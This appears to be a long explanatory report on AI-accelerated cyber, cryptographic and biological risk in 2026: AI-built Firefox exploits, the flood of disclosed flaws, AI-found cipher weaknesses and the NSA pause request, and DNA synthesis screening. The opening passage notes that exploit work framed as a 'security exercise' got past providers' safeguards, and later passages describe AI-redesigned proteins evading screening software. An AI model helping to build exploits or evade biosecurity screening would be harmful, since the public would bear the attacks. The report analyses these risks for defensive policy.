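The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would still have had to escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview was also not available to the public. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a later exercise at Epoch AI that removed both limits. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who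 merely opened the test page would have lost a file from their computer.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours, though the researchers spent over $100,000 in total, including the cost of building the test environment. They called the task a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. For the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a second flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending, but Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

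Both browsers now ship updates every week. In the earlier study, the median Firefox fix had been public for 19 days before its release, so an attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would have had about 17 days to use it. With weekly releases, a fix that becomes public at a random point in the cycle waits 3.5 days on average. The same attacker would then have an average of 1.8 days to use the exploit, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. An attacker who needs only 12 hours would have 3.0 days. These weekly-release figures assume that every fix goes into the next release and that users install it at once.

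Mozilla could remove the rest by keeping each fix private until it ships, as Ament and colleagues recommend. But the Windows results show that attackers can also develop exploits from the finished update, so users would still need to install it within hours.

### Black October

By June the new discoveries were showing up in public records. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organisations that month, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Microsoft's monthly patch release averaged about 100 flaws before June, but had 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). Most of these flaws were in widely used products, in old code that AI models were now reading thoroughly for the first time.

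OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites (Forlini, 2026, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*). On 21 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in the language (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). Details leaked while researchers were still trying to get the flaw patched, and attempted attacks surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*). Experts quoted by ABC News called it one of the most notable vulnerabilities in recent memory (2026, *What to know about the AI-detected security hole*).

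The PHP flaw doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. Defenders found it first, using AI, and the title of Booth's article suggests they avoided the worst. But their discovery started a race to fix the flaw before attackers could exploit it, and for many sites the quickest protection was to go offline. The surge in attempted attacks doesn't show how many attackers got in.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. A major flaw emerged the following week in Java, which about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. In the same period, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Reporting by The Wall Street Journal suggested that hurried patching caused the outages.

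This gives cautious administrators a reason to delay patching, as hospitals did before WannaCry. In *The internet needs a nap (and you do, too)*, Largent (2026) urges security teams to put stability and knowledge of their own systems ahead of reactive patching. This advice is sensible for the many flaws nobody will ever attack, but dangerous for flaws like the PHP one.

### How many flaws did attackers use?

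Far fewer than researchers found. Security organisations keep lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and these grew much more slowly than disclosures:

| Comparison | Disclosed flaws | Flaws known to be exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco Talos, end of June against a year earlier | +49% | +13% |
| Cisco Talos, end of September against a year earlier | +105% | +37% |

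The June figures come from Cisco Talos (2026) and the September ones from Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026). Rosendahl finds the 37% rise less dramatic than it sounds, because the list had already grown by 30% the year before. Attackers had also exploited only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's when Microsoft published the fixes, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026).

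The Talos figures are less reassuring when split by quarter. They appear to compare each year's running total with the same months of the year before. If so, and if 2025's flaws were spread evenly over the year, disclosures in the third quarter alone were about 3.2 times their level a year earlier, and newly exploited flaws were up about 85%. This rough estimate suggests that exploitation sped up over the summer, after VulnCheck's figures end.

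VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year put the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, similar to the two previous years, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Attackers seem to have been exploiting older flaws sooner, without exploiting more of the new ones in their first month.

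Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that AI's effect so far has been "real but modest". The figure is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws hasn't caused a wave of attacks. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who use AI themselves, because they don't publicly report the flaws they find with it.

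Other firms found faster exploitation. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited in three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In VulnCheck's data, only about 40% of the exploited flaws were attacked within a month. VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in obscure website plugins, which may explain part of the difference. The data also cover different periods, so attackers may actually have become faster.

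Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, though investigators can easily miss it. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and what kinds they find.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that the weights of GLM-5.3, which he regards as equally capable, had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

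Lambert was responding to warnings about Mythos and similar capabilities. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers closer to the truth.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits the claim after the PHP flaws. Lambert largely stands by it but is "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. He still sees a large gap between finding an exploit and doing harm. To use Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would have to set up a website and get people to visit it. He argues that the trouble has so far mostly affected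 companies that run large digital services, but he doesn't rule out that public infrastructure could be next.

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they accept that the model also helps defenders. This is compatible with much of what Lambert says, since attackers can become more capable without causing a catastrophe in the first three months.

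Lambert is right that the worst predictions haven't come true. But GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent about four months using Mythos to repair software. An attacker with Mythos in early April would have faced a version of Firefox that still had all 271 flaws. The calm after GLM-5.3's release could therefore mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked.

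It is also early to judge. Lambert wrote less than three months after the model came out, and in VulnCheck's data the median flaw took 80 days just to go from publication to known exploitation. If attackers began to use GLM-5.3 in September, much of the evidence would not appear until winter.

### Has the flood peaked?

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads work on its core, sees signs that it has. The Register reported his view on 9 November, according to Hendrix and Faler. Researchers at Cisco Talos expect something similar for software in general. Dontje argues that the numbers will level off once the backlog of old code has been checked with AI and developers use AI to check new code before release.

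Overall disclosures showed no sign of peaking by mid-November. Talos counted a little over 70,000 disclosed flaws by the end of September, and the total passed 100,000 about six weeks later. If the two counts are comparable, that is roughly 650 new flaws a day, up from about 200 a day at the end of June. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, reportedly warned on 14 November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there wouldn't be time to patch critical infrastructure.

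Torvalds could still be right about Linux. Many capable people read its code, so AI may have worked through its backlog of bugs sooner than it will for obscure programs. But after a fix is made in Linux's core, companies that build products on Linux must add the fix to those products, and the people who run them must install it. The work of installing fixes can therefore keep growing for months after discoveries slow down.

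### The new bottleneck

Defenders now find flaws faster than they can report them, repair them and install the repairs. In May, Anthropic had a backlog of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Volunteer projects are slow to check reports and write repairs. Well-staffed companies such as Mozilla and Microsoft write repairs quickly but take longer to get them onto people's machines. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, an option that few hospitals or town councils have.

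The exploitation data also suggest that slow patching is a problem. A third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's September figures dated from 2025 or earlier, which he takes as a sign of a patch gap. The share was 46% in June, but the fall isn't clear evidence of progress, because the current year's flaws make up more of the list as the year goes on. More searching by defenders wouldn't help with a flaw that has been public for a year. The race model's warning about slow installation has therefore held up well, although its numbers are invented and can't be used to estimate how many attacks follow.

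Defenders can save time by installing urgent fixes first. Cisco Talos counted about 3,700 flaws with the highest severity scores in the first half of 2026, and a standard forecasting system gave 95% of them less than a 5% chance of exploitation. But these forecasts are based on which flaws human attackers found worth exploiting. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as "unlikely" or "less likely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for at least one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

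A better way to relieve the bottleneck is to write software that needs fewer patches. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical software in languages such as Rust that prevent common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of attack. Mozilla's redesigned sandbox blocked one route of escape this way, and it kept working against a model that nobody had when Mozilla built it. Such work is slow, and Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of old code. Until more software has these protections, whether defenders stay ahead of attackers depends mostly on how quickly people install existing fixes.

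## When encryption weakens, should research be restricted or the ciphers replaced?

A weak cipher is harder to deal with than a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla can fix by sending an update to every user. A cipher is a mathematical method for scrambling data, and a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses it, however carefully the program was written. In 2026, AI companies told the US government that unreleased models had found such weaknesses. The government urged organisations to change ciphers sooner and reportedly asked the companies to stop looking for more weaknesses.

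### What public-key encryption protects

The simplest kind of encryption uses one secret key both to scramble a message and to unscramble it. But a shopper and an online shop have never met to agree on a key, and an eavesdropper may see everything they send each other. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, solves this with a pair of keys. The shop publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other secret to unscramble it.

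A toy version of RSA, the best-known method, shows how this works. The shop multiplies two secret prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes the product, 55, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, a customer works out 4³ = 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9. The shop raises 9 to the power of its private number, 7, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate the private number. Real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, which no published method can split in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs using a different hard problem and much shorter keys.

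The private key can also produce a digital signature, which proves that a message came from the key's owner. Someone who broke the encryption could read other people's messages, and someone who broke the signatures could impersonate a bank or send out a fake software update that computers would accept as genuine. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank passwords, private chats, cars and a city's electrical grid among the things that cryptography protects.

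Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the intended replacements as algorithms that run on ordinary computers but are designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first standards for them in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

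Both ends of a connection must support a new cipher before they can use it. If a bank dropped RSA and elliptic curves tomorrow, it would cut off every customer whose phone supported nothing newer. The bank therefore has to support both old and new ciphers for years, and during that time an attacker may be able to force a connection to use an old one. A longer key can help in the meantime if the new attack is only somewhat faster than the old ones.

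### Export controls and the Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption itself. It classed strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the decade companies could freely export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a Berkeley student found the right one in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which American customers could use, would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long to find.

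Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. By then, MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

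The Clipper chip of 1993 was an attempt at compromise. It would give telephone users strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. To make this possible, each chip sent an identifying field with every call, and the receiving chip checked the field against a 16-bit code. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could try false fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then have strong encryption that the government couldn't open. The scheme was voluntary, few people outside government bought the chip, and criminals had no reason to choose it while PGP was free.

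The government relaxed most of the export controls in January 2000, under pressure from software companies that were losing sales abroad. The controls had been of some use to the government because they kept strong encryption out of many foreign products for years, though only the intelligence agencies know what they learned as a result.

The weak ciphers stayed in use after the rules that had required them ended. Software makers had built "export" ciphers into web servers and browsers so that American and foreign products could connect, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone positioned between a vulnerable browser and a website could make them use a 512-bit RSA key. Breaking such a key cost about $100 in rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's, still accepted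 these keys.

Logjam, an attack announced two months later, worked in much the same way against another method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of preparatory calculation the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. A restriction meant to keep foreigners' encryption weak was still putting Americans at risk 15 years after the government dropped it.

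### What the AI companies found

Two separate sets of discoveries became public within a week, and press coverage sometimes ran them together.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, independently |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography now in use |
| What outsiders can check | The published papers | Almost nothing |
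| Danger today | No practical attack, according to outside cryptographers | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to the government |

Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company first showed them to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the new standards use.

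On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office revealed in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The statement did not name the ciphers. The NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster transition.

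On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

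NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The security expert Christopher Soghoian points out that this seems to refer only to the lattice papers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what others have said or guessed about the rest of the research. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA told operators to remove that common 256-bit elliptic curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken".

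Valsorda's inference is reasonable but far from proven. Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods on the removal list are approved for US national security systems, so the list could simply reflect existing policy.

Cryptographers also use "broken" for less severe failures than most people do. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A new attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a serious break, though it would still take about 40,000 years at the same speed. The worry is that somebody would improve it, as often happens with attacks on ciphers. So the finding could be a break even though, as the government says, there is no immediate danger.

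### Why migration takes years

Organisations often don't know where they use public-key cryptography. It can be in a website, a payment terminal, a door lock or another company's software. The NSA's six steps therefore begin with an inventory, as R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) explains. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes later steps, such as updating the systems that issue digital certificates and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can patch. Some of that equipment will need replacing. So that the problem doesn't grow, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

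Key agreement is the easier part to replace, at least on the web, because a few companies control most browsers and large servers. Cloudflare said that by October 2025, post-quantum encryption covered most of the human traffic it handled. Signatures are harder to replace. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, which matters for a cheap chip with little memory. A device must also be able to check the new signatures before anyone can safely stop using the old ones.

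NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out which standards have to go and what replaces them. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST's October report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which discourages their use without banning it. Ivezic adds that the report confirms a route to official approval for hybrid key exchange, which is useful when people have doubts about both old and new ciphers because it combines one of each, so an attacker has to break both.

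The deadlines for replacing the ciphers vary. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with their most important systems due by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. Otto, however, describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Soghoian reports that NIST intends to publish a faster timetable soon.

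Replacing ciphers hastily is also risky. Soghoian fears a rush like the one to correct dates in old software before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He cites the recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning about sudden network changes. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but advises a "measured approach" for most users.

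### Messages that attackers have already recorded

A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. The sender can't protect the recorded messages later, even by installing a better cipher, because they remain encrypted with the old one. Repairing a software flaw, by contrast, at least stops anyone who hasn't yet attacked.

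The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for judging the problem. Let X be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, Y the years until migration is complete, and Z the years until attackers can break the old cipher. An organisation is in trouble if

X + Y > Z

If attackers recorded every message, the excess, X + Y − Z, is how many years' worth they could read while the contents still matter.

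Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 20 years after they are sent, switching to a new cipher takes five years, and attackers will break the old cipher in ten. Then 20 + 5 − 10 = 15 years' worth of messages are exposed, from those sent ten years ago to those sent just before the switch is complete. Delaying the attackers by a year reduces this to 14, because another year's worth of old messages will no longer need to be secret when the cipher is broken. Completing the switch a year sooner also reduces it to 14.

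But if the recordings are recent, migrating a year early helps more than delaying the cipher's failure by a year. If attackers began recording only five years ago, they will hold ten years' worth of messages by the time the hospital has migrated. All of these messages will still be sensitive when the cipher fails, even if the failure is delayed by a year. Finishing the migration a year early keeps a year's worth of messages out of the archive.

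Delay is more useful for short-lived secrets, such as a password that the hospital changes every three months. Suppose attackers will break the cipher in four years and migration takes five. The passwords would be exposed for about 15 months, and delaying the break by that long would remove the danger. Delay is also more useful for most signatures, because a forged one is worthless once computers stop accepting the old method.

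### Should the laboratories stop looking?

Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Its two anonymous sources said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported the request in Axios that day, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

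The NSA is considering going further and has shared draft rules with the companies. The rules would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' use of commercial models to search for weaknesses, and let the NSA see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. It says the clearances could be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

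The comparison with the 1990s is limited because export controls restricted a defence, whereas the current proposals restrict the search for attacks. Export controls failed partly because anyone who had a copy of PGP could make another, but a discovery that nobody has made can't be copied or stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work. If only a few companies can do this research today, the government also has far fewer people to persuade than it did with PGP. As long as the new ciphers are sound, the main advice would be to replace the old ones quickly, whatever the laboratories found next.

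OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic are less accommodating. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they defend testing models' ability to break codes because early warning gives defenders time. Both companies have an interest in continuing the research, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives.

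A pause binds only the laboratories that agree to it, and foreign ones can carry on. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of the agency's sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, they could have closed most of the gap in cryptography. The American lead has probably shrunk by less than that, because American models have kept improving in other ways and would be more capable when the work resumed. Still, a lead of a few months is short compared with the years most organisations will need to migrate. A pause might last long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to finish migrating, but probably not for hospitals and power companies.

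Withholding the details of an attack is easier to justify than stopping research. Unlike a software patch, a replacement cipher is years away for many users, so publishing a method now would mainly help attackers. Whether to name the affected ciphers is less clear. Naming them would show attackers where to look, but the published guesses already do that. An administrator who knew that P-256 was the problem could also replace it first, perhaps with longer RSA keys as a stopgap. The NSA's guidance already suggests 3,072-bit RSA for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum ciphers.

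Secrecy has also made it harder to judge the danger. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe seemingly mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how severe the threat was, while the price of bitcoin plunged.

The proposed first look is also a problem because the NSA benefits from weaknesses that other governments don't know about. It kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret to use it for spying. In this case, according to VandeHei, the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, which counts in its favour. But a rule would give it the same control over later discoveries, including any it preferred to keep secret. One of Reuters' sources added that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

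A long pause would do the most harm to the replacement ciphers. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and new ones can fail suddenly. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers had studied the mathematics behind it for more than a decade without finding such an attack. Governments are now asking the world to adopt lattice ciphers within a few years, just after an AI model found a better theoretical attack on the problems behind them. If the pause covers those ciphers too, the laboratories best able to find a fatal flaw won't be looking for one while everybody else installs them.

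## Can screening and public health defences stop AI-assisted biological attacks?

Engineers can write a new cipher before anyone breaks the old one, but scientists usually have to know a disease before they can make a vaccine against it. In December 2020 Britain approved the first Covid-19 vaccine to have passed a large trial, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. By then, about 1.5 million people had died of the disease.

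Some protections could work sooner. Companies that make DNA to order can check what they are making and for whom, which may keep an attacker from getting the material. If an attack happens anyway, early detection, respirators and clean air can slow the spread of the disease, whoever started it. None of these is yet good enough to rely on alone.

### How much does AI help a novice?

Growing a dangerous germ takes manual skill as well as knowledge, so a model that answers expert questions might still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. AI looks more helpful in written tests than in laboratory tests.

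Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. A good plan is still a long way from a weapon, but Anthropic added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies also added stricter safeguards in 2025 after similar tests.

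The best laboratory test of whether AI helps novices is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

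Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because just nine people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

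AI seemed to help people get started. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task depended on exact details. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and it shows that a written test can be very misleading. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are better at long tasks and at correcting their own mistakes. A lack of manual skills also held the novices back. The trial did not include trained biologists, who already have those skills and might gain more from expert advice.

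### From an order to a refusal

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA over the internet, much as a designer might order a printed part. This makes suppliers a natural chokepoint, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Screening usually has four steps:

1. **Order.** A customer sends the supplier a sequence, which is a string of the four letters that make up the genetic code.
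2. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares the order with known genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags anything too similar.
3. **Customer check.** Staff confirm who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.
4. **Decision.** The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

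The customer check is the expensive part of screening, because a person often has to do it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that checking each flagged order costs €100, though some companies say it costs about $20. If the software flags one order in a hundred, a €100 check adds an average of €1 per order. More sensitive software would catch more dangerous sequences, but it would probably also flag more harmless ones. If it flagged five orders in a hundred, the average cost would rise to €5 per order, and more scientists would have to wait for their materials.

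### The redesigned proteins

Comparing sequences works well when a dangerous gene resembles one in the database. AI design tools can weaken this check by proposing a protein that may do the same job as a known toxin but has a noticeably different sequence.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this threat on a computer. They used openly available tools to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through the screening software that suppliers use. Some of the software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions, so the team worked with developers to write and distribute patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an account of the same project, reports that the patched software detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work,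 according to computer measures.

As with Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, developers fixed the weakness before most attackers could have exploited it. Far fewer people needed to install this fix because there are fewer DNA suppliers than web browsers. But the 97% figure covers designs made with the tools of that time, and the remaining 3% may include working designs.

A computer score alone cannot establish whether a redesigned protein works. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. They concluded that the design tools available at the time could not reliably rewrite a given protein so that it still worked and escaped detection. They also found that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money. The danger in 2025 was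 therefore smaller than the computer results suggested, although better design tools would increase it.

Screening software will need more patches. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening methods may now be inadequate without patches because of advances in AI agents. They work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They remain optimistic about better algorithms but accept that screening could become "less robust than we previously hoped".

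NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This early demonstration puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without stopping them from working. A supplier could use the mark to recognise where a design came from, but only if the design tool adds it, and an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't.

### Screening needs suppliers to comply

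Screening is another gatekeeper strategy, and its weak point is the supplier who doesn't screen.

DNA suppliers began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed what DNA synthesis could do by making poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. Many large suppliers later formed a consortium whose members promise to screen, but no company has to join.

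Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. RAND explains that they bear the cost and delay of screening while society as a whole benefits, and that customers can move to a cheaper or faster competitor. This may be why American DNA makers have asked for regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter that their leaders signed in June, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI companies also have an interest in safeguards that apply to another industry's products, but that isn't a reason to reject the request.

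Governments have got this far:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Scientists with federal funding must buy from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 | Two bills in Congress that could extend screening to private buyers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance that suppliers and users may follow | New legislation under consideration in August |
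| European Union | No EU-wide legal duty to screen | The Biotech Act, which would make screening mandatory |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must use software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an adversary, whereas the previous system relied on suppliers' own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible.

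But the policy is enforced through federal funding, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. The House bill, introduced on 31 August, was still in committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the executive policy may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without any treaty, to keep access to American customers.

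Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's laboratory, are harder to control because no supplier sees each order. The new policy requires machines bought with federal money to refuse any job that verified software hasn't approved, with some allowance for offline use. It doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall worries about these older machines, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop machines essential to their plan, yet they know of nobody who works on it full-time.

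British rules are looser. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone in the country who makes or buys synthetic DNA, but it is only guidance. In August ministers were considering changing the law to require checks on customers and reports of worrying orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

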